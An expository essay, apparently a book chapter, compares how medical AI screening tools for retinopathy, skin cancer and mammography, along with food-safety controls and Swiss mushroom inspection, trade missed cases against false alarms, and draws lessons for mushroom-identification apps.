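IDx-DR gave no result for 33 of the 852 people whom the specialist centre had graded, because their photographs weren't good enough. Ten of the 33 had the disease, so a clinic has to arrange another examination for anyone who gets no result. Counting those ten as missed would lower the sensitivity to 83%. Almost a quarter of patients needed drops to widen their pupils before they got a result, often because of cataracts.

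This kind of refusal would also suit a mushroom app, which could decline to suggest a name until it had a sharp picture of the gills and the whole base of the stem. Unlike most of the abstention methods in the fourth section, a separate check on the photograph doesn't rely on the classifier's confidence.

IDx-DR also has an unknown class, because it checks for only one disease. A patient who gets a negative result may think their eyes are healthy. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and IDx-DR gave six of them a negative result. That result covered only the disease the system was built to detect, so those six may still have needed an eye doctor.

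An almost identical version had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory image set, ten points higher than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to photographs taken by office staff and partly to a stricter comparison, since the trial's graders worked from a wider view of the retina than the AI was given.

Results since then have depended heavily on how doctors define the disease. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review, describes a Dutch test in which sensitivity was 91% under one grading scale and 68% under another. For disease that threatened sight, sensitivity was only 62% to 64%. Some of those missed patients would still get a referral if the system graded their eyes as moderately diseased. The maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics use the system, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, but that doesn't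 show how many cases it misses.

### A skin test that names the worst possibility

DERM, from the London company Skin Analytics, assesses moles and other marks that a GP has referred as possible skin cancer. Its developers choose the sensitivity they want, and can then lower the program's threshold on a set of lesions with known diagnoses until it catches that share of cancers, accepting the false alarms that result. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) gives targets of at least 95% for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma, two dangerous cancers, and 90% for basal cell carcinoma and two conditions that can come before cancer. Such targets still imply a judgement about how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed cancer, though nobody has to state that number.

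DERM reports the most dangerous diagnosis that crosses its threshold, even if another is more likely. If it gave a lesion a 95% chance of being a harmless mole and a 5% chance of being a melanoma, it might answer "melanoma". This is close to the rule for mushrooms in the third section, and it makes the program look inaccurate. Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, studied its use at a hospital in Salford. Among 318 lesions that doctors later biopsied, DERM named the exact diagnosis for 29%, compared with 62% for dermatologists, but it caught 95% of the cancers. The team worries that a wrong name could influence the doctor who sees the patient next, and suggests showing only "malignant", "premalignant" or "benign".

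Trained staff take the pictures using a phone with a dermoscope, a magnifying lens with its own light. If DERM labels all of a patient's lesions benign, the hospital can discharge the patient from the urgent cancer pathway. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* explains that these patients are advised to keep watching their lesions and return if one changes. If DERM gives any other label, an NHS dermatologist reviews the case.

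The main dispute about DERM is whether a person should also check the lesions it clears. Thomas and colleagues, some of whom work for the company, reported on two hospitals where a consultant dermatologist reviewed every planned discharge. With the older version of DERM, the reviewers overturned 583 of 1,561 discharges, and 12 of those patients turned out to have cancer. With the newer version, they overturned 734 of 1,783, and none of those patients had cancer. The team concluded that the evidence supported dropping the second check.

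That conclusion is slightly stronger than the data support. By the 3/*n* rule from the fifth section, finding no cancers in 1,783 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 600. This limit also assumes that the reviewers missed no cancers, because nobody biopsied the lesions that both DERM and the reviewer considered harmless. A cancer among those would come to light only if the patient returned. None had come to light by the time of the report, but some patients had been discharged only recently. In *Response*, a reply to critics, the team accepted part of an objection about patients missing from the data, but argued that it did not substantially undermine the results.

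The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments and tests to use, changed its mind about DERM. Its draft guidance, NICE's *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), called for more research before the NHS used it. The final version, NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), allows three years of use while hospitals and the company gather more evidence. The committee considered two studies that compared DERM with dermatologists:

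| Study | DERM: sensitivity | Dermatologists: sensitivity | DERM: specificity | Dermatologists: specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DERM-005 (dermatologists saw pictures) | 94.0% | 97.0% | 73.3% | 71.9% |
| DERM-003 (dermatologists saw patients) | 96.0% | 93.8% | 45.0% | 77.4% |

The committee found no evidence that DERM misses more cancers than dermatologists do. But neither study was designed to show that the two perform equally well, and in DERM-005 the lower end of the interval for DERM's sensitivity was 84.7%. The committee also heard that adding a human check could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%, which would cut missed cancers by more than half.

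NICE requires a human check for patients with black or brown skin, because the studies included hardly any of them. DERM also can't assess the palms, soles or skin under the nails, where people with darker skin are most likely to develop melanoma. In all, it can't assess about a quarter of the lesions on the urgent pathway. For other patients, NHS England suggests that hospitals start with a human check and drop it once they are confident in how the system works locally.

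The Salford study is the most useful evidence since then, because the hospital's own doctors ran it. They followed the first 1,230 lesions DERM assessed there. Independent dermatologists checked 311 lesions that DERM had diagnosed and referred 80 of them for an appointment. Four that DERM had called benign were cancers, one squamous cell and three basal cell carcinomas. Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that removing the human check may be premature.

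If DERM had cleared all 311, it would have missed 1 cancer for every 78 cases it cleared. The company's own monitoring suggests a lower rate. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that DERM is right 99.5% of the time when it rules out cancer, which would be 1 miss in 200. The two figures may be consistent, because with only four cancers, the true rate in Salford could be anywhere from about 1 in 300 to 1 in 30.

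The human check in Salford also looks like good value. It found four people with cancer and sent 76 without it to an appointment, or 19 needless appointments for each cancer. At the company's price of £17 for a second reader, checking 311 lesions would cost about £1,300 per cancer found, excluding the appointments. In the earlier study, the checks on the newer version would have cost far more and found nothing, so whether they are worthwhile depends on which hospital is more typical.

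The NHS's South East region nevertheless began introducing DERM at all 18 of its hospital trusts in October 2026, with the option of discharging patients without a dermatologist seeing them. Stanciuc reports that 25 trusts already used DERM, and that the company says it has been used on 250,000 patients and has found more than 25,000 cancers. If DERM finds 98% of cancers, as the company's monitoring suggests, it has also missed about 500, although human reviewers will have caught some. The company expects hospitals in the region to discharge up to a third of urgent referrals early, freeing 13,500 hours of consultants' time a year. In Salford, 22% of lesions needed no visit to a dermatologist.

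### A second look at mammograms

In the German breast screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's four X-ray images independently. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior colleague and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. The programme still found only about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

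*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of software that helps radiologists read screening mammograms. The software, from the Berlin company Vara, uses two sets of neural networks. One set, tuned to miss as few cancers as possible, is used to tag scans as normal. The other, tuned to raise as few false alarms as possible, is used to pick out highly suspicious scans. Each gives a score between 0 and 1 and has its own threshold. The developers set the thresholds on older German scans so that about 60% would count as normal and 1.5% as highly suspicious. The software does not label the rest.

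| Software's result | Share of scans in the AI group | What the radiologist sees | Median reading time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 59.4% | A "normal" tag in the list of scans to read | 16 seconds |
| No answer | 39.1% | Nothing | 30 seconds |
| Highly suspicious | 1.5% | Nothing at first, then an alert if the radiologist finds nothing | 99 seconds |

The software shows the alert only after the radiologist has reached a decision. It then marks the suspicious area for a second look, and the radiologist can accept or reject the suggestion. This order limits automation bias because the radiologist has already examined the scan alone. The "normal" tag doesn't have that protection because it appears before the radiologist reads the scan.

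The study covered 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software raised an alert on 2,233 scans that a radiologist in the AI group had judged unsuspicious. Radiologists changed their minds on 1,077 of these, and 204 of those women had breast cancer. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected.

Screening with the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. The 204 cancers found after an alert are about 0.8 per 1,000, so they could account for most of the difference. The recall rate was about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it.

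These comparisons depend on a large statistical correction, because radiologists chose when to use the software. Some used it to read the scans tagged "normal", then switched to their usual program for the harder ones. Before the correction, the AI group had the higher recall rate, 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. Eisemann and colleagues tested the correction in several ways and got similar results each time, but a randomised trial would not have needed this correction.

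The software tagged 262,055 scans as normal, and radiologists found cancer in 45 of them, or 1 in 5,800. That rate includes only the cancers that somebody noticed. If the software and both radiologists overlooked a tumour, it would not appear in the figures until the woman had symptoms or came to her next screening. Eisemann and colleagues expect data on these missed cancers after two to three years of follow-up.

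### Cancers that appear between screenings

The Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or a control group, has already measured these later cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results for almost 106,000 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In the AI-supported group, the Transpara software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination.

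The researchers then counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. The table also gives the number of cancers found at screening, taken from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a paper by an expert panel.

| | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
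| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, and false alarms didn't rise noticeably. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women, 1.5% in each group had a false alarm.

The trial was designed to show that using AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The result therefore narrowly meets the trial's standard, but it doesn't establish that AI prevents interval cancers.

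Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms in that time. Some would have been found at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm. Higher sensitivity is good evidence that AI helps radiologists find cancer, but weaker evidence that it helps women live longer.

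Even with AI, screening missed about one cancer in five. Better software might find some of those, but others may have been too small to see or may have started growing after the scan.

### What regulators ask for

A regulator first needs to know what a medical device is for. The FDA authorised IDx-DR to detect more-than-mild retinopathy in adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. DERM's stated use excludes patients under 18, rashes, open sores, lesions under tattoos or hair, and anything already biopsied. Such limits keep much of the unknown class away from the classifier, as long as someone checks each case against them. Stating the use also helps with Richard Jeffrey's problem of not knowing how people will use a probability, because the maker has to name the use before collecting the evidence.

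The evidence then has to match that use. The developers of IDx-DR stopped changing its software before the trial began, tested it in the kind of office where it would be used, and had ordinary staff operate it. In Europe, riskier devices go into higher classes and face closer scrutiny. DERM was in the lowest class at first, moved to Class IIa in the UK in 2022, and now has a European certificate in Class III, the highest. A licence doesn't oblige a health service to use a device, so NICE could ask for more evidence about a product that was already legal to sell.

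Makers must also monitor a device after release and report certain incidents. Thomas and colleagues note that British and US regulators don't specify which data to collect or how often. They recommend agreeing in advance how hospitals will share biopsy results, searching for patients who return with the same lesion, and investigating every missed cancer, as a panel of three dermatologists and an AI expert does for DERM. Routine checks found that staff had taken a few pictures with the wrong kind of lens, which testing the software alone would not have revealed.

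Monitoring matters because a classifier's results can change after a successful trial. When researchers ran Google's mammography AI at 12 NHS sites, the scans differed enough from earlier ones that the threshold needed resetting, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. Software updates can also change results. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of Transpara on Norwegian scans. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. In a system like MASAI's, the score determines who gets a second radiologist, so an update could change that without anyone intending it. This update was an improvement, but a hospital would need to check how an update affects its own results.

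Mushroom apps could adopt most of these practices. A developer could state that the app is for recording adult specimens in Denmark, test it for that use, and ask users to report what an expert or a hospital later found. Getting those reports would be the hardest part, because most foragers eat or throw away their mushrooms before anyone can check them, whereas hospitals routinely send biopsies to a laboratory.

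### The harm from false alarms

The adjusted figures imply that, of every 1,000 women in the AI group of the German study, about 31 without cancer were recalled for more tests and about four had a biopsy that found no cancer. Eisemann and colleagues note that false alarms cause anxiety, uncertainty and invasive procedures. Lowering the threshold until 10% of women were recalled would mean recalling more than 90 healthy women per 1,000 to find at most a few more cancers.

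Radiologists in the AI group read even the scans tagged "normal". They recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers, or about 94 healthy women recalled for each cancer. If nobody had read those scans, the workload would have fallen by more than half, and the recall rate, which was about the same as without AI, would have been 15% lower. Even ignoring the radiologists' time, reading them is worthwhile only if missing a cancer is more than 94 times as bad as a needless recall. Many people would say it is, but a programme short of radiologists might find more cancers by using their time elsewhere.

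Finding more disease can harm patients even when the classifier is right, a problem with no real equivalent in mushroom identification. With AI, the German study found 1.4 cases of ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk ducts) per 1,000 women, compared with 0.8 without it. Although some of these cases would have become dangerous, others never would, and those women would have been treated unnecessarily.

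Skin checks also produce false alarms. Some health workers told NICE that DERM might lead to more biopsies by labelling low-risk lesions as high-risk. DermaSensor, a US device, uses scattered light instead of photographs. *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Melanoma Diagnosis* gives it a sensitivity of 95.5% but a specificity of only 20.7% to 32.5%, so it refers most of the harmless lesions that doctors test with it. Only 6% of Britain's urgent skin referrals turn out to be cancer. If a device refers nearly everyone, specialists have less time for people with cancer and for people with painful skin diseases who are already waiting.

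A forager usually loses only a few mushrooms to a false alarm, as long as the app doesn't send people who haven't eaten anything to a poison centre. A mushroom app can therefore use a much stricter threshold than doctors could.

### After the all-clear

It would be a mistake for mushroom apps to copy medicine's targets. DERM aims to catch at least 95% of melanomas, but an app that caught 95% of death caps would pass 1 in 20 of them as safe. The table shows how often people cleared by each system turned out to have the disease, and what happens to them next.

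| System | People cleared who had the disease | Next chance to find it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IDx-DR, 2018 trial | 1 in 23 | An eye examination a year later |
| DERM, company's figures | 1 in 200 | The patient watches the lesion and returns if it changes |
| MASAI, AI and radiologists together | About 1 in 650 | Symptoms, or the next screening |
| PRAIM, scans tagged "normal" | 1 in 5,800 known so far | Radiologists read the scan anyway |

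The rates differ partly because the disease was more common in some of the groups tested. IDx-DR has a higher sensitivity than Swedish screening with AI, but retinopathy was so common in its trial that a far larger share of the people it cleared had the disease. For the best program in the 2023 mushroom competition, about 1 in 700 specimens labelled non-poisonous was actually poisonous, which is close to the Swedish rate. However, someone who eats a death cap may need a liver transplant within days, while a woman with an interval cancer still has a good chance of effective treatment.

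Screening programmes invite a known population, and staff can look up each person's age and history, whereas the developer of a free app doesn't know who will use it or what they will photograph. A professional at the clinic also explains the result, arranges the next appointment and can overrule the program if a lesion looks wrong. A forager using a mushroom app takes the photo, eats the mushroom and is often the only person checking the answer.

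Medicine has also had the advantage of standard equipment, but that is changing. In June 2026 Skin Analytics (2026) announced European certification for DERM Zero, a version that works with a standard smartphone. Skin apps have done much worse on pictures people take at home than on clinical ones. *From ABCD to AI* reports that apps advertising 95% sensitivity often struggle to reach 80% when ordinary people use them. A certified product may do better, but only a test on pictures taken by its users would show that.

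People can also show a mole to a chatbot instead of a doctor. *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (Lynch, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on 200 biopsied lesions. Each diagnosed 42% correctly, compared with 62% for a small, older network that Lynch, a dermatologist, had trained on skin images. Both chatbots mistook a melanoma on an ear for a harmless growth and said that the patient could be discharged. Someone who got that answer at home would be in much the same position as the forager, but would have weeks or months, rather than hours, to ask a doctor.

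## How food safety keeps dangerous items off the plate

Food factories throw away thousands of good items to catch a few dangerous ones. They can afford to, because each item costs little and customers never see the rejects. Wild mushrooms are harder to control because identifying one is harder than reading a thermometer. Switzerland relies on trained inspectors who handle the whole harvest, and indirect evidence suggests they miss very few deadly mushrooms. Packaged mushrooms can get much less scrutiny. In one American study, a bag sold as porcini contained a poisonous relative of the death cap.

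### One step, one limit

The standard method in food safety is *hazard analysis and critical control points* (HACCP). Pillsbury, an American food company, developed it with NASA and the US Army in the 1960s to keep food from making astronauts ill. Testing finished meals was a poor way to guarantee this, because a test destroys the meal and untested meals may still be contaminated.

A company that uses HACCP follows its product from delivery to sale and lists what could make it dangerous. It then looks for *critical control points*, the steps where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to a safe level. Each point has a *critical limit*, which staff or a machine can check by taking a measurement. If a measurement falls outside the limit, the company holds the affected food until someone decides whether to treat it again or destroy it.

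Dairies, for example, commonly pasteurise milk at 72°C for at least 15 seconds, which kills the most important harmful bacteria. A sensor measures the temperature, and if it drops too low, a valve sends the milk back through the heater, so nobody has to look for bacteria in each litre.

Foraged mushrooms also go through several steps before anyone eats them. Cooking is a control point for many bacteria, but amatoxins survive it, so identification is the last step that can keep a death cap off the plate. A threshold of 1% or 0.01% on an app's estimated probability of danger resembles a critical limit but is harder to check. Staff at the dairy can check their sensor against a second thermometer, while the app's estimate may be confidently wrong about a species missing from its training data. A limit on photo quality, like the one in the eye test IDx-DR, would be easier to check, but the app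 could still misidentify the mushroom.

### Glass in the soup

Inspection machines do a job close to the app's, because they examine every item and pass or reject it. On an X-ray line, packs travel on a belt between an X-ray source and a detector. Glass, metal and hard bone absorb more X-rays than soup or meat, so they show up as darker spots. Software compares the spots with a set limit, and an air jet or a mechanical arm pushes any suspicious pack into a locked bin. Thin plastic and soft bone are much harder to find, because they absorb X-rays about as well as the food around them.

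A hypothetical production line fills 10 million pots of soup, 200 of which contain a piece of glass. The inspection machine catches 95% of the contaminated pots and wrongly rejects 0.1% of the good ones.

| | Rejected | Passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pots with glass | 190 | 10 |
| Good pots | 10,000 | 9,989,800 |

About 98% of the rejected pots are good. If each costs 50 cents to make, the company loses €5,000, or about €26 for every pot containing glass that it catches. An injured customer and a recall would cost much more.

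Customers never hear about these false alarms because the factory puts rejected soup in a locked bin. The developer of a mushroom app can copy the factory's strict limit, but the app can only warn its users. If 98 out of 100 warnings were wrong, users would soon stop trusting the app, and a user who doesn't believe a warning can still eat the mushroom.

Factory staff also test the machine with ordinary packs that contain a known object, such as a glass bead of a fixed size. They typically do this at the start and end of each shift and at regular intervals in between. If the machine misses a bead, they stop the line and hold everything it has passed since the last successful test. With hourly tests on a line that fills 5,000 pots an hour, they would have to inspect up to 5,000 pots again.

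These checks are useful because they quickly reveal changes such as a failing detector. They can't establish how often the machine misses real glass. By the 3/*n* rule, 60 successful checks rule out only a miss rate above about 5%, and only for pieces like the beads.

An app developer could run a fixed set of death cap photographs through the live service every day, and withdraw the app if it missed one. When a test fails, the factory can still recover pots from its warehouse, but people will already have eaten some of the mushrooms. If the developer kept a record of the app's answers, it could alert everyone who had seen "edible" in the past day. Treatment for amatoxin poisoning works best early, so the alert could help even those who had already eaten the mushrooms.

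### When discarding gets expensive

Throwing away doubtful items wastes more good food when good and bad items look alike. Nut processors have this problem with aflatoxins, poisons from mould that can cause liver cancer. A few nuts often contain most of the poison. Suppose 1 peanut in 10,000 contains 100,000 micrograms per kilogram and the rest contain none. The average is 10 micrograms per kilogram, well above the European Union's limit of 4 for peanuts that are ready to eat. If a laboratory ground up 1,000 peanuts from this lot, the sample would contain no contaminated peanuts about nine times out of ten.

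Processors can sort the nuts individually as well as testing samples. In an optical sorter, the nuts fall past cameras or lasers, software compares each nut's colour with a limit, and a puff of air removes those that fail. But colour indicates mould damage, not the poison itself. Some contaminated nuts look normal, and many discoloured ones are harmless.

Suppose one setting removes 90% of the contaminated peanuts and 5% of the good ones, while a stricter one removes 99% and 30%. On a lot worth €20,000, the first setting wastes about €1,000 and brings average contamination down to about 1 microgram per kilogram. The second wastes €6,000 and brings it below 0.2 micrograms. Few processors would pay for the second, since the first already meets the limit.

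Throwing food away is also a greater loss when the food is valuable or the people who gathered it depend on it to eat or earn a living. A hobby forager who lives near a supermarket loses very little.

The laboratory test measures the poison itself, so its weaknesses differ from the sorter's, and it can catch a batch whose bad nuts look normal. A forager who checks one mushroom with three photo apps gets less protection from the extra checks, because all three apps rely on the same visible features.

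### Selling a wild mushroom

Rules for selling wild mushrooms also rely mainly on identification, but they usually assign it to a person. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a model Food Code, which states adopt at different times and often change. Minnesota's 1998 code, which Baysal and Carlton (2024) describe in *All Mushrooms are Edible*, followed the FDA's 1995 model. It required an expert approved by the regulator to inspect each mushroom and find it safe. North Carolina's code still had a similar rule in 2017, according to the state health department's notice *Wild Foraged Mushrooms in North Carolina Food Establishment* (NCDHHS, 2017).

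By the 2017 edition of its Food Code, the FDA had replaced this rule with one that bars a restaurant or shop from selling wild mushrooms unless the regulator has approved the business to do so. The new rule no longer requires an expert to inspect each mushroom. South Dakota's Office of Health Protection chose to follow the newer version because the state's own rule relied on a "mushroom identification expert" without any standard for who counted as one (OHP, 2024).

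Approval can still depend on an expert. The Georgia Department of Agriculture's *Wild-Harvested Mushrooms* uses the newer wording but requires the person who identifies the mushrooms to complete a course. Minnesota still requires a certified harvester to inspect every mushroom, and the Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes' *Wild Mushrooms* also requires the buyer to keep a record of the species, date and weight for 90 days, which would help investigators trace a poisoning. In Iowa, *Wild Mushrooms* (2021) calls for a statement that the expert identified each mushroom while it was fresh and that it was not mixed with other species.

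The requirement to inspect *each* mushroom matters a lot for apps. Suppose a forager picks 40 similar mushrooms, one of which is a death cap, and photographs one at random. The death cap has a 97.5% chance of not being in the picture, so even a perfect classifier would probably miss it. An app could tell users to photograph every mushroom, but few people would photograph all 40.

Regulators can also limit which species people may sell. Claypool reports that Rhode Island considers the whole *Amanita* genus too risky for commercial sale, although it includes some edible species. The FDA counts more than 5,000 fleshy mushroom species in North America, of which about 15 are known to be deadly and another 60 toxic, but nobody has tested the vast majority for toxicity. A list of permitted species is safer than a list of banned ones because it excludes untested species.

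Swiss markets have had such lists since 1926, according to VAPKO, the Swiss association of official mushroom inspection bodies. But the experts who write them can be wrong. The yellow knight, which has killed people, used to be sold at Swiss markets. Krueger and Zoller's *Du nouveau en toxicologie fongique* quotes a 1930 guide that recommended the funeral bell, which contains amatoxins, as edible.

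A mushroom app could use the same principle and show "edible" only for a short list of species with no dangerous lookalikes. That would reduce the harm from species the classifier wasn't trained on, but it wouldn't help when the classifier misidentifies one of those species as one on the list.

In 2002, Switzerland stopped official checks on mushrooms for sale at markets. Sellers are now responsible for their own products, as food companies are under HACCP. The authorities carry out spot checks and inspections based on risk.

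### What Swiss inspectors find

Official inspection continues for people who pick mushrooms for themselves, and in many places it is free. The forager brings the whole harvest to a station, where an inspector identifies the species, decides whether they are edible, and checks for larvae, mould and age. The inspector also explains how to cook the mushrooms that pass. In the 1920s, inspectors at the Zurich markets destroyed suspicious batches as well as toxic ones.

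Mushroom inspectors must pass an exam that includes mushrooms like those people bring them. VAPKO Suisse romande's *Règlement d'examen pour expertes et experts en champignons* (2025) requires candidates to inspect a basket in which some mushrooms are cut, wormy, mouldy or missing the base of the stem. Many tests of identification apps use specimens in much better condition.

For the station in Basel, Gass and Schiess also count the inspections that found deadly species.

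| Year | Inspections | With poisonous species | With deadly species |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 788 | 31 (4%) | 12 (1.5%) |
| 2023 | 175 | 40 (23%) | 0 |
| 2024 | 508 | 58 (11%) | 3 (0.6%) |
| 2025 | 473 | 57 (12%) | 2 (0.4%) |

Over the four years, inspectors found deadly species in 17 of 1,944 inspections, or about 1 in 114. The year with the smallest share of poisonous finds had the largest number of deadly ones, so a developer couldn't use the base rate for poisonous species to estimate the rate for deadly ones, or the reverse.

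National figures are higher. Swissinfo's *Mushroom poisoning on the rise in Switzerland* gives an older count of about 20,000 harvests, in which 40% contained mushrooms unfit to eat, 15% poisonous species and 2% to 3% lethal ones. LAGuS, the health office of the German state of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, reports that in about 2,200 consultations, advisers removed 150 highly poisonous mushrooms, including 41 death caps and 45 funeral bells.

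Much of what mushroom inspectors reject would not poison anyone. *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (Brülhart, 2026) reports that a small station near Fribourg confiscated 3.4 of 113 kilograms of mushrooms. Of the confiscated mushrooms, 3 kilograms were inedible, wormy, mouldy or otherwise worthless, and 16 grams were deadly. Even an app that identified species perfectly would not catch spoiled mushrooms of an edible species, such as rotten porcini.

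### How often do inspectors miss one?

These figures don't measure how many dangerous mushrooms the inspectors overlooked, but the number of poisonings gives a rough limit. Swissinfo (2023) reports that in 2022 inspectors carried out 28,000 inspections, released 33 of 40 tonnes of mushrooms and removed a record 54 kilograms of deadly ones. Switzerland had no serious or fatal mushroom poisonings that year, even among people who skipped inspection.

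If 1.5% to 3% of those harvests contained deadly species, as the Basel and older national figures suggest, inspectors saw roughly 400 to 800 such harvests. None led to a serious poisoning, so by the 3/*n* rule, the rate of misses causing serious illness was probably below 1%. For comparison, the best AI models in Quesma's first test gave edible names to about 12% of the poisonous mushrooms they were shown.

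The comparison favours the inspectors because they had whole mushrooms, while the models had one photograph of each. Some inspectors' mistakes may also have gone uncounted because people threw the mushroom away or only nibbled it, and 2022 was an unusually good year. A fair test would give both the same specimens and count every error. Still, Swiss doctors evidently trust the inspectors. Tox Info Suisse's *Symptoms of mushroom poisoning* (2024) describes official inspection as the key criterion for judging whether death cap poisoning is possible.

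Inspection also prevents false alarms. When someone falls ill after eating uninspected mushrooms, doctors may have to treat them for amatoxin poisoning before they can confirm it. Krueger and Zoller's figures add up to 220 reported treatments with the antidote silibinin between 2019 and 2024, but tests confirmed no more than five amatoxin poisonings in any of those years. Krueger and Zoller attribute the other treatments to a lack of inspection and count them as avoidable complications and costs.

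In one teaching example, a family has stomach pains and diarrhoea a few hours after eating four kinds of mushroom, and calls the poison centre at 00:45. A photograph of the basket shows only three kinds. The father drives the leftovers to an expert, who finds only mushrooms with tubes or folds under the cap. All the deadly species with amatoxins have gills, so the expert can rule them out without identifying every piece. By 01:45 the family knows it is safe, and that the likely cause was a bolete cooked for 10 minutes instead of the 20 it needed.

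An app could use the same reasoning. Recognising gills is much easier than choosing between thousands of species, so the app could treat any mushroom with gills more strictly, whatever species the classifier named. If the user had photographed the underside of every piece, a lack of gills would rule out amatoxins. It wouldn't prove that the mushroom was safe, because some poisonous species have tubes instead.

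The last amatoxin death that Tox Info Suisse has documented was in 2009, whereas Brandecker and colleagues recorded four deaths in northern California in a single season. Inspection doesn't explain the whole difference, because Swiss hospitals also give silibinin early, while American ones don't routinely stock it, and the Californian season was exceptional.

Even so, the service is shrinking. French-speaking Switzerland has lost 18 stations in 25 years, while demand for inspections has risen by 20%. In its petition *Sauver le contrôle des champignons*, VAPKO asks parliament to make every canton provide inspection stations. Swissinfo reports that where there is no station, foragers tend to send in photographs of doubtful mushrooms instead. An inspector working from a photograph has much the same evidence as an app.

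### Porcini with gills

Shoppers may assume that someone has checked the mushrooms in a packet. In *What's for dinner this time?*, Cutler and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption on 16 products sold as containing wild mushrooms, including dried pieces, powders, soups and sauces. They bought the products from supermarkets in Salt Lake City and a large online retailer. They copied a short stretch of DNA that differs between species from each product, sequenced the copies and matched them against a database.

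The 16 products contained 28 species. Only five products had a label that accurately described the contents, and that count includes a mix that listed porcini but contained none. Many of the "wild" mushrooms were cultivated ones, such as button mushrooms and shiitake, which cheats the customer but is unlikely to hurt anyone.

One bag of dried "porcini" was far more worrying because it contained *Amanita pseudoporphyria*, a relative of the death cap that can cause kidney failure. A survey of poisonings in southern China recorded 22 people who had apparently eaten this species, four of whom died. The species is also fairly common in markets in Yunnan, and one review lists it as edible under certain conditions. A buyer in Utah would not have known that it was in the bag, let alone what those conditions were.

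The team also tested three fragments from the bag separately. One gave no readable DNA sequence, but the other results confirmed that the bag contained this *Amanita*. The evidence against a second product, a powder, was much weaker. Only one of two runs found a trace of a species related to the poisonous brown roll-rim, and that trace could have been a laboratory artefact.

Porcini have a spongy layer of tubes under the cap, but pieces with gills were visible through the packaging, so anyone who knew this difference could have rejected the bag. Several customers had written in reviews that the mushrooms made them ill. The team told the retailer in July 2019, but the product was still on sale when they wrote the paper.

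This was a failure to use existing food safety controls. In an earlier survey, only 31 of the 49 US states that responded regulated the sale of wild mushrooms, and the team knew of no US rules on selling them online. The FDA's newer rule and the older type of state rule can both exempt packaged mushrooms that come from a regulated processing plant, on the assumption that the plant has checked them.

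Sixteen products are too few to show how common the problem is. Even if the team had chosen them at random, one dangerous product in 16 would be consistent with a true rate from 0.2% to 30%. Tests in Hong Kong were more reassuring. Lum (2026), in *Wild Mushrooms*, reports that the city's Centre for Food Safety tested more than 150 mushroom samples for toxins between January 2023 and June 2026, and all were satisfactory. That result is still consistent with a rate of up to about 2%, and it is weak evidence about packets that Americans buy online.

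An image classifier at the packing plant could use a camera above the belt to detect gills among the porcini pieces. The task is narrow, and the fixed lighting and known background are much better conditions than those for a phone app in the woods. Staff could test the classifier every hour with a few gilled fragments and discard anything doubtful. However, no camera could have identified the species in the powders.

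### Allergens and other invisible hazards

The same limit applies to allergens. A photograph of a curry doesn't show whether the cook thickened it with ground cashews, and milk protein in a sauce isn't visible. An app meant to detect allergens from a photo of a meal has to identify the dish and look up its usual ingredients. If 5% of portions of a certain pesto contained cashews instead of pine nuts, an app that recognised the pesto every time would still miss the cashews in those portions.

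To support a claim that an app detects allergens, its developer would have to compare the app's answers with laboratory tests of the same meals. Comparing the answers with dish names would show only that the app recognises food. The comparison would also need to include plenty of meals with unexpected ingredients, since those are most likely to hurt someone who already avoids the obvious dishes.

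An app that reads the ingredients list on a packet makes more sensible use of a camera than one that examines the food, because the list can name an allergen that isn't visible. But the app can't correct a wrong label, and two of the products in the American mushroom study had no ingredients list. A portable chemical sensor measures the allergen more directly, but only in the sample that the user puts into it, so it could miss a nut elsewhere on the plate.

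Factories control allergens before food reaches the customer, at stages a consumer app has no access to. They keep ingredients apart, clean equipment between products, test surfaces for leftover protein and make sure each product goes into the right packet. Cameras can help with the last step by comparing every label with the one that should be on the line.

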